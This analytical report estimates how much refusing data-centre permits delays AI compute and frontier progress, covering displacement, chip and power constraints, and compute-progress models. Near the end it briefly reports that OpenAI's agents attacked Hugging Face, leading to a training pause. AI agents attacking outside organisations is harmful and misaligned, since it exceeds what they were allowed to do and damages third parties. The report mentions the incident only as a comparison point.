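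A government forecast that the bureau relied on contained the missing evidence. In the forecast's high-cost case, coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 than in the main case, and the country used 16% less of it. That makes b, the responsiveness of demand to price, about 0.3. If, for illustration, other mines had raised output by 1% for every 1% rise in price, d, the share of blocked coal they replaced, would have been 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.77, and more than a fifth of the blocked coal would never have been burned. The court did not choose a number or require the bureau to use an economic model, and it left the existing leases in place. Later rulings have given agencies more latitude in such reviews, but that does not affect the economics.

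### Refused wind farms in Britain

Wind farms are like data centres in that a local authority decides on a project whose benefits mostly go to people elsewhere. *The Economic Costs of NIMBYism* (Jarvis, 2025) studies about 4,000 large wind and solar projects proposed in the United Kingdom since 1990, using a government database that, unusually, includes refused projects.

Planning authorities initially approved 41% of the wind projects and 73% of the solar projects. Developers appealed in almost a quarter of the wind cases and won about half of those appeals, which raised the final approval rate for wind to 51%. Some refusals therefore only delayed projects on the same site, much as in Saline Township.

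Jarvis then estimates the costs and benefits of every project, including the fall in nearby home values, and asks which set of projects would have been best. Britain could have had the same amount of renewable power for 18% less by choosing different projects within each local area and letting the dates change. Choosing across areas while keeping the dates fixed would have saved 26%. Approving every project whose benefits exceeded its costs would have added 55% more wind and solar power. Most of the worthwhile projects that went unbuilt had been refused permission.

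Jarvis does not measure displacement, so the 55% should not be read as capacity lost to refusals, which would imply a low d. He values each refused project as an addition to what Britain built, holding prices and costs fixed. If a refusal in one district led a developer to build in another, or encouraged the government to support more offshore wind, the calculation still counts the refused project as a loss. His cost results are more useful here. They are consistent with refusals pushing investment towards worse sites, which would add costs even if all the refused capacity were replaced, although refusals are not the only reason developers built the wrong projects.

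### Which lessons apply to data centres

Coal mines need a coal seam and wind farms need wind, but a training campus mainly needs power, land and a fibre connection, which several regions can offer. This should make d higher for data centres than for wind farms. Buyers' behaviour points the same way, because b is small if Depp is right that AI companies would rather pay extra than wait. Unlike drivers and power station operators over the years, AI developers have no cheaper alternative to turn to.

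Chip supply also makes data centres different from oil pipelines. An oil producer without a pipeline can leave the oil in the ground, but if chip factories are already producing as much as they can, refusing a campus does not reduce the number of chips they make. Somebody will buy those chips and look for another site with power. As long as there is one, the industry's total compute stays nearly the same and d is close to one. If powered buildings are scarcer than chips, however, the refusal does reduce the industry's compute, and the chips lose value while they wait because newer chips keep coming out. Which input is scarcer changes from year to year.

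The idea of a single market with interchangeable units carries over least well from oil to data centres. A refinery can usually replace Canadian oil with similar oil from Venezuela, but OpenAI cannot use a gigawatt that opens at a rival's campus. However, the few companies that do most frontier training are large, which may speed up replacement, since a company with ten projects under way can expand another if one is blocked, without starting again.

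The energy studies also concern quantities over many years, whereas the pace of frontier AI depends on when data centres open. Oil that reaches the market two years late still adds to emissions, but a data centre that opens two years late may have missed an entire generation of models. Energy models usually allow time for markets to adjust, so a value of d taken from one would be too high for the first years after a refusal.

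### Choosing a value of d

None of these comparisons gives a value of d that can be used directly in the delay formula. The oil model gives 0.4 and the coal illustration 0.77, but buyers in both industries probably respond more to price than AI developers do. In Singapore, d seems to have been low for about two years and close to one after that. For a single American campus and the industry as a whole, a reasonable guess is that d is below 0.2 if there is only a year to replace the lost capacity and between 0.8 and 0.95 if there are four or five, with the most uncertainty for the years in between.

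The time a developer has to find another site runs from the refusal to the date when the campus would have opened. A county may refuse a rezoning three or four years before that date, but a state agency that withholds an air permit from a finished building, as at Project Jupiter, leaves almost no time. The later refusal therefore has a much lower d, even if the two campuses are the same size.

If a financed 1 GW campus would certainly have opened and the industry adds 50 GW a year, refusing the campus just before it opens (d = 0.1) puts the industry's compute about six and a half days behind until a replacement arrives. Refusing it four years earlier (d = 0.9) puts compute about 17 hours behind. For a randomly chosen proposal (p = 0.3), the early refusal causes an average delay of about five hours. These figures assume that AI progress slows in proportion to compute.

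The campus that replaces a refused one may well be late too. Khaleej Times reports an estimate by the property firm JLL that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months last year, with residents' objections, grid connections and equipment among the causes. But the refused campus might have been late for the same reasons, so only the replacement's delay beyond what the refused campus would have had counts towards the effect of the refusal.

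## Analyses of what limits the supply of compute

Adding compute takes chips, memory, buildings, electricity, workers and money. The one in shortest supply is the binding constraint, and more of the others adds no compute until that shortage eases. A refused permit reduces the supply of sites, or of power at a site. It reduces the industry's total compute only if sites or power were already the binding constraint, or if the refusal makes them so.

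### A small example

Suppose the industry has enough chips next year for 40 GW of data centres, and sites with power for 45 GW. It can add 40 GW. If local bodies refuse 3 GW of sites, 42 GW remain, so the industry can still add 40 GW. If they refuse 8 GW, it can add only 37 GW, which is 3 GW less than the chips would allow.

Capacity lost = R − (S − C), or zero if the result is negative

Here R is the capacity refused, S is the capacity of the available sites and C is the capacity that the available chips can fill. The 5 GW surplus of site capacity absorbs the first refusals, and after that each refused gigawatt reduces usable capacity by a full gigawatt. In the delay formula, the industry's d is one until the surplus runs out and zero afterwards, so the average of about 0.63 across all 8 GW does not apply to any single refusal.

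In real markets, the chips and the spare sites may belong to different companies, so one company can have chips in a warehouse while a rival has a finished but empty hall.

Gigawatt figures can also be hard to compare, because some cover whole sites and others only IT equipment. Analysts have to convert chip sales into gigawatts. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, and estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* counts only IT power. If the 40 GW of chips in the example were IT power and the 45 GW of sites were whole-site power, the sites could hold only 30 to 38 GW of chips, so there would be a shortage of sites rather than a surplus.

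### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines logic, which does the computing, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic busy. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic and joins it to the memory, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

The shortage has already moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the limit during 2025. All three memory makers have in effect sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

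Logic was easier to get, because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone makers for more. It is becoming harder to get as the main AI chips all move to the same TSMC process, N3. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. They wrote in March that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for two years, because it has to build more factory space before it can install more machines.

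The main source of N3 capacity that TSMC could switch to AI chips is the capacity phone makers use. Chiam and colleagues calculate that TSMC could have made about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips if it had moved a quarter of phone makers' 2026 N3 wafers to AI. Those chips would fill roughly 2 GW of data centres if they drew as much power as the previous generation, which is close to the 2.3 GW that SemiAnalysis expected moratoriums to delay.

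The extra chips would also need memory, which is harder to free up. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and ordinary memory has become so expensive that manufacturers no longer earn more by switching to HBM. A 10% fall in sales of consumer devices would free up only about 3% of the world's memory supply.

### Electricity and grid equipment

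Many analysts have treated electricity as the main limit. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from a Washington think tank, called it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. A course page for Stanford MS&E 435 also labels energy as binding, citing annual growth of 15% in energy capacity and 45% in chip production. These growth rates alone don't show that energy is the limit, because a slow-growing input can stay plentiful for years if there was a lot of it to begin with.

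Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power will add months to construction times, but not years. It assumes that American AI data centres will need 100 GW by 2030, which is more than most forecasts, and considers where the power could come from:

- **Gas:** Two of the three largest turbine makers plan to produce more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, although many of these will go to other countries or other customers.
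- **Solar:** At the 2024 rate of installation, the United States would add 200 GW in five years. Because the sun does not always shine, this might support only 40 GW of data centres.
- **Flexible demand:** Utilities build the grid for a few hours of very high demand, so it has spare capacity most of the time. According to one study, the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, mostly during those hours.

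The argument also rests on cost. Epoch AI estimates that chips cost about ten times as much as power in the largest data centres, so a company would rather pay far more for electricity than leave chips idle. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, puts power generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost. Paying double to get generators sooner would therefore add only about 7% to the total.

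This is a good argument that the country can find enough power, but a weaker one that a particular campus will have it on time. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Some transformers need a tap-changer bushing, which takes three to five years to arrive. Suppliers are slow to expand, partly because turbine makers built too many factories in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that never came. A transformer plant that Hitachi Energy announced in 2025 will not open until 2028.

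Companies can also use money to overcome equipment shortages more easily than permitting obstacles. A company can outbid other buyers for a turbine, but it can't get an air permit by offering more money, although it can pay a community in return for support. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, says the country is technically able to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that AI needs, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. If so, Epoch AI's optimism depends partly on public bodies approving the new gas and solar plants.

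### Workers and money

The 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, had more than 5,000 construction workers. Dwarkesh Podcast scales this up to 417,000 workers for 100 GW. By the same ratio, the 60 GW that SemiAnalysis counted as under construction in October 2026 would need about 250,000. The United States alone has about 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians, so a shortage is more likely in the skilled trades. Developers respond by paying high wages, housing workers on site and ordering factory-made sections that need less assembly. With these measures, labour seems more likely to delay individual sites than to set a fixed limit on the whole industry.

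Finance has not been the tightest limit so far either. In August 2026, a study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But in June, Epoch AI had calculated that five large technology companies' capital spending was about to exceed their operating cash flow. The buildout therefore increasingly depends on lenders and investors, whose willingness to fund it can change faster than a factory can expand.

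A company's own decisions can also limit its compute. In 2025 SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft had frozen work on several campuses, each of hundreds of megawatts, that already had energy and all the necessary approvals. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says Anthropic was short of compute in early 2026 because it had signed fewer contracts than OpenAI, fearing bankruptcy if its revenue grew more slowly than expected. More local permits would not have helped in either case.

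### Why analysts disagree about the current limit

Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, says that scaling power in the United States "will not be a problem". His colleagues Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote in March 2026 that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". Yet in October Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, wrote that memory and logic were "possibly becoming" the top constraint in 2027 and 2028, which implies that something else was the top constraint at the time. That same month, Patel and another colleague told the journalist Kantrowitz that demand for compute was outpacing supply and that construction, financing and equipment were all holding the industry back.

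Other commentators expect a shortage of data centres rather than chips. The Week quotes a Bloomberg columnist who warned in autumn 2026 that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centres. A Wall Street Journal columnist found it odd that chip makers were not more worried, and suggested they might be unable to tell how much data-centre capacity was being built and how much was being idled.

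The price of renting a Hopper, an Nvidia chip almost two generations old, was rising in early 2026. A shortage of either new chips or new buildings would make a chip already running in a building with power more valuable, so the price rise does not show who is right. Large stocks of unused chips would be better evidence of a building shortage, and finished halls waiting for chips would be better evidence of a chip shortage.

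There is little public evidence of a surplus of either AI chips or finished data-centre halls. Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November 2026. The property firm JLL's vacancy rate of 1% suggests that few finished halls lack a tenant, although some tenants may still be waiting for chips. Both chips and halls are probably scarce, with at most a small surplus of either.

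Companies order chips and buildings to match, but they have good reason to secure slightly more sites than they need. Chips account for 60 to 70% of a data centre's cost and lose most of their value in about three years, so an idle chip is much more expensive than an idle plot of land. When the first permits are refused, companies can build on their spare sites instead. But if companies come to expect refusals, they may order fewer chips. A few years later, chips would appear to be limiting the supply of compute, when the real cause was a lack of sites.

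How much a single permit refusal would reduce compute in 2027 depends largely on how much data-centre capacity opens. SemiAnalysis forecasts about 50 GW, roughly what the whole world had built by the end of 2024. If the industry had chips for 40 GW, as in the earlier example, that would leave a surplus of 10 GW of sites, and a single refusal would not reduce compute. Brad Gerstner's forecast of about 25 GW would instead leave a shortage of 15 GW, so a refusal would reduce compute by the site's full capacity.

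SemiAnalysis has the better evidence, because most of the 40 campuses in its satellite images are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. These campuses alone would nearly reach Gerstner's total. The rest of the 50 GW is less certain, and the article has no comparable figure for chips.

### What developers do when they lose a site

Large developers that lose a site often turn to other land they already hold. They also submit new designs, or move to old industrial land or to areas outside town limits, where they need fewer approvals. There are many potential sites, but far fewer have power. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that requests to connect large users to American grids total more than 1,000 GW, most of them speculative. Companies such as Lancium and Cloverleaf now sell or lease land that has a grid connection or will soon get one. Even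 on such land, a campus of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build.

If the grid is the problem, a developer can generate power on site. Small gas turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large, more efficient plants, but can cost over 50% more. Buyers commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. The turbines also need an air permit and a gas supply, so avoiding the grid can expose a project to more public decisions, as happened with Project Jupiter.

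Expanding an existing campus avoids the search for land and usually some of the approvals. The developer Crusoe says its planned 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW. But the largest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, and some towns forbid expansion, as Saline Township did in its settlement. There seem to be no published figures for the typical cost or time of an expansion. An operator can also replace old chips with newer ones, which helps if power is scarce but new chips are available. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, so the same power supply can support more computing.

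Renting compute is the quickest option. The price given in Patel's interview is $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt. Capacity becomes available when other customers' contracts end, and the highest bidder gets it. Renting doesn't add to the industry's total compute, but it can move compute from ordinary businesses to frontier developers. A shortage of sites may therefore hurt smaller AI companies and other cloud customers before it slows research at OpenAI or Anthropic. This means d can be higher for frontier AI than for the whole industry, as long as the leading developers can outbid everyone else and other customers still hold enough compute.

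A company that cannot find one very large site can spread a training run over several smaller ones. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then exchange their results, update their copies of the model and start the next batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a 10 GW run across 23 sites, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and exchanging the results would take less than a quarter of a second. A 100-day run would therefore take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

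This is a calculation, not a test at that scale, but Epoch AI reports that Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked sites of about a gigawatt each. Companies still prefer a single campus where they can get one, because a network has more parts that can fail. Splitting a run also means dealing with more local governments, although each one matters less. If a county refuses one 400 MW site in a group of 23, the cluster loses 4% of its power, rather than all of it as with a single 10 GW campus.

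A developer that builds abroad avoids American local politics but has to deal with local politics in the host country. Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week. International crises are another risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The extra cost and time of building abroad vary too much between countries for a general figure.

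### When the constraint is likely to change

A county usually rules on a data-centre campus years before it would open, so chip supply in the opening year matters more than supply when the county votes. SemiAnalysis expects many new data centres in 2027, while memory and advanced logic chips remain in short supply. If that is right, losing a few sites due to open that year would reduce the industry's compute little, if at all.

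Sites and power could replace chips as the binding constraint in 2028 or 2029 if chip makers expand on schedule and refusals continue to spread. Chiam and colleagues describe a TSMC timetable under which the N3 shortage should start to ease in about 2028. New memory factories may open around then too. Data centres due in 2028 or 2029 are also more exposed to the moratoriums of 2026 than those due in 2027. If sites and power do become the constraint, refusing a 1 GW campus due in 2029 could leave up to a gigawatt of chips idle until someone finished a replacement, whereas refusing one due in 2027 might not reduce the industry's usable compute at all.

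Patel expects chips to be the limit again by 2030, this time because ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, will not be able to build enough of them. A fall in demand for AI would instead leave a surplus of both chips and sites. Forecasts this far ahead deserve little confidence, since the main shortage moved from packaging to memory in about a year.

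## Models linking compute to frontier progress

When a refusal does leave AI developers with less compute, their progress slows only to the extent that it depended on that compute. The delay formula represents this dependence as e, the number of days frontier progress slips for each day compute slips. Nobody has measured e directly, but economists and AI researchers have modelled how compute and research work combine to produce better AI, and their results imply a range for e.

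### Where a developer's compute goes

With less compute than planned, a developer may have to make its next training run smaller or start it later. Its researchers can test fewer ideas, so they find fewer ways to make training more efficient. It can also serve fewer paying users, which leaves less money for next year's chips.

Most of developers' research and development (R&D) compute goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs, which produce the released models. The rest went to experiments and other training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. A developer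 that is missing a data centre is therefore likely to cut experiments before it gives up a flagship model.

Serving users also takes a large share of compute spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of roughly 60 to 40. Epoch's figures come from press reports of the company's projections.

Suppose a company with this split expected 100 units of compute, 60 for research and 40 for inference, but gets 90. It can protect its research for a while by cutting inference to 30 units, though its users then get a quarter less service than they would have had. If it has promised all 40 inference units to customers, research drops to 50 units. A 10% shortage of compute can therefore reduce research compute by between 0% and about 17%.

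Cutting service is expensive when customers want more than the company can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, some inference capacity also belongs to cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, and the developer may be unable to switch it to research. But serving users is getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much. A company could therefore have held its service at last year's level with a little over half the compute it used then.

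Developers can also train for longer on fewer chips, but they have already used much of this option. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and developers have economic reasons not to go beyond that.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve at a rate that depends on compute for experiments, with an allowance for good ideas becoming harder to find. After a short adjustment period this gives:

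Growth in task length = k × (growth in training compute + m × growth in experiment compute)

Here k is how strongly task length responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and m is how strongly the algorithms respond to experiments. Because both are constants, when growth in compute slows, growth in task length slows in proportion.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether k is constant. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each includes models of several sizes that the developer trained with nearly the same methods. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, across a roughly 10,000-fold range. The rise levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the test covered only two families, so the researchers do not consider it decisive.

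Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI agents that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The delays would be even longer if k falls as models grow.

These delays result from compute growing more slowly year after year. A refused campus would cause a much shorter delay because it sets compute back only once, after which growth returns to its previous rate.

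Whitfill and colleagues also consider the case where algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute, using an estimate that staff account for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research effort. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% rather than 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grew much more slowly than its compute, so hiring explains little of the past growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task-length measure, suggests a somewhat smaller effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms.

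The AI Futures Model, built by a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is more complex. It estimates when AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding. Its default settings, which are Kokotajlo's, give 2030. After Senator Sanders announced his national moratorium, one of the model's developers simulated a complete halt to the growth of compute for training and experiments. A halt from the start of 2027 moved the date to 2039, so the remaining work took about four times as long. A halt from the start of 2029 moved it only to March 2031, about 2.2 years after the halt began instead of 1.2.

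The difference arises because a halt stops new compute but leaves existing machines running, and by 2029 developers would have far more machines and less work left to do. Because those machines keep running, a halt has almost no effect at first. The loss grows as the experiments that researchers could not run begin to matter.

Much of this result depends on judgement. The model's developers assume, partly from interviews and surveys, that ten times as much compute for experiments would multiply research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as much coding labour would only double it. On those assumptions, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute.

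### Whether researchers can replace missing compute

How far e falls below one depends partly on whether researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so if the two can replace each other, the companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. An elasticity above one means the inputs are substitutes, while one near zero means that adding more of either input is almost useless without more of the other.

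Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, which suggests that each can easily replace the other. But a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the models it is meant to improve, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the same spending data gave an estimate of about zero, which implied that researchers could not replace experiments at all. The estimate fell because the price of such an experiment had been rising faster than researchers' pay.

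The 27 yearly observations are not enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later put the share of R&D compute used for experiments at 90%, which looks very different, although the two sources may define training differently. The result depends little on the exact fraction, but the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over the years.

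Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could settle the question by giving its teams random amounts of staff and compute. It could more easily ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No developer seems to have published results from either method.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could keep up this rate of improvement on the machines they already have, new data centres would matter much less.

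In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gain came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8 compared with an LSTM, the older type of model that transformers replaced. Even after adding other improvements from the literature, they could explain a factor of less than 100 at this small scale.

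They then trained both types of model at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extrapolating the measurements to the typical training budget of notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the largest models, gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save more compute in larger models.

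If this is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from more compute. A compute shortage would also make good ideas harder to find, because an idea that saves a lot of compute in a large model may show little benefit in a small test.

The extrapolation is long, however, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out better training data and most of the newer methods that teach models to reason. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had searched the results of published models for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. The experiments are better evidence on this point, because compute and algorithms improved together over time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically in published results.

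In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) makes the opposing case that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He lists 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

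This is strong evidence that researchers can innovate on small machines, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because Barnett counts all innovations equally, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few produce most of the gain. Barnett's data also show that the compute required doubled every year among innovations that needed a significant amount.

Researchers could adapt to a compute shortage in other ways. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that they could get better at predicting large results from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or switch to methods that need less compute. Developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one by improving the software around it, such as the tools that let it work as an agent. None of these changes needs a new data centre, but researchers already have good reasons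 to make them, so only the extra effort prompted by a shortage would count as adapting to it.

### A range for e

One refusal delays compute by some days, after which compute grows at its usual rate. The effect on progress depends on how much of a normal day's progress comes from growth in compute. If that growth accounts for 60%, a day without it still brings 40% of a normal day's progress, so each day of delay in compute delays progress by 0.6 days, and e is 0.6.

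According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Because these gains multiply, their shares should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where training compute supplies about 58% of the total. So e would be nearly 0.6 even if algorithms improved at the same rate without new compute. A more recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at 10-fold a year, which would lower e to about 0.4.

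If algorithmic progress also depends on compute, e is higher. If compute supplies 70% of the growth in research effort, as the AI Futures Model assumes, e is almost 0.9. Whitfill and colleagues' model also gives 0.9 when it includes staff, and 1 when it includes only compute. Results like those of Gundlach and colleagues support the upper part of this range.

These values apply to R&D compute. If a developer protects its research by cutting service to users, research absorbs only part of a compute shortage. If research bears between half of its proportional share and all of it, e for the company's total compute lies between about 0.2 and 1. A middle value is 0.6, but this is a judgement, since no developer has disclosed what it cuts first. For a few months, e could be close to zero if a company cuts service to users enough to spare research, or above one if its commitments to customers force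 it to cut research by more than the proportional share.

A single company that falls behind can also copy its rivals. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the follower still needs months to train its own model. Losing one campus would leave a far smaller gap, so copying could close more of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a county refuses a 1 GW campus. Assume that the campus had a 50% chance of opening on time if the county had approved it (p = 0.5), that other sites replace 80% of the lost capacity (d = 0.8), and that the industry adds 50 GW a year (A = 50). The refusal then puts the industry's compute back by

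365 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.73 days

With e at 0.6, frontier progress slips by 0.44 days, or between 10 and 11 hours.

The delay is much longer if the campus was meant for one of the leading developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together add 4 GW a year, which is plausible for early 2026, the same refusal delays their compute growth by about 9 days. The delay rises to 91 days if the campus would certainly have opened and nobody replaces it, provided that the capacity is missing for at least that long.

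The 4 GW estimate was probably too low by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At the rental prices Dylan Patel gives, $10 billion to $13 billion a year per gigawatt, the increase would pay for about 3 GW. As a check, OpenAI's 2025 budget would have rented an average of 1.3 to 1.7 GW at the same prices, and Clawdbytes (2026), summarising Epoch AI's work, reports that the company had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* says that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year. This implies that Anthropic is adding another 2 to 3 GW a year. Together, the two companies seem to be adding 5 to 6 GW a year.

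| Case (every input is an assumption) | G | p | d | A | Days before e | Days if e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal, whole industry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| One refusal, OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| The same, late 2026 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Early 2026, certain to open and never replaced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 91 | 55 |
| All the capacity in SemiAnalysis's audit, never replaced | 2.3 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 17 | 10 |

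The figures for the whole industry and for the leading developers are compatible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI held 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they also take a quarter of new capacity, they add 12.5 GW a year, and refusing a campus meant for one of them delays the three by about 3 days on average. A campus with an unknown user has a one-in-four chance of being theirs, which lowers the average delay to 0.7 days, the same as the industry figure. The industry's A is therefore suitable for an anonymous proposal, but a smaller A is better if the application names the user.

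The result depends most on displacement (d). It is 18 times larger if a permit is refused just before a data centre opens (d = 0.1) than if it is refused years earlier and there are good alternatives (d = 0.95). Considering only OpenAI and Anthropic instead of the whole industry changes the result 9- to 12-fold. Varying e across its range changes it 5-fold, and raising p from 0.3, the value for a typical proposal, to 1 changes it about 3-fold. But if p is near zero, the result is also near zero, whatever the other values are.

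For an ordinary rezoning several years before a campus opens, d is probably between 0.8 and 0.95, and the choice of A then matters more. Knowing who the campus is for and whether it has finance, power and equipment would help more than better research on e.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. The two-week pause was about 30 times as long as the 0.44-day delay to the industry from one average refusal.

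That comparison is a little unfair, because the pause affected only one company. If OpenAI alone adds 3 GW a year, refusing a 1 GW campus meant for it would delay its progress by about a week on the same assumptions. The pause probably delayed OpenAI by less than the full two weeks, since its other research continued and it could use the idle chips elsewhere. A refusal may therefore affect a company about as much as a safety pause, but only if the campus was meant for that company.

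### When AI does the research

All these models rely on a period when people did nearly all AI research. That is changing, which could raise or lower e.

AI systems might improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress speeds up without any new compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration and estimate how close it is. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, the acceleration begins once each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers have reported that its models make them about four times as productive, and the index rose by 16 points over the same period, an average gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, which would put the gain further below the threshold, but say the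 gain per point has been rising.

Above the threshold, existing data centres would drive most progress, so losing one future campus would matter less. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, so their model would no longer apply.

But automated researchers also run on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that loses a data centre keeps its human researchers but loses some of its automated ones along with the experiments, so automating research pushes e towards one. Automated researchers may also produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available training compute, after which further progress requires more chips.

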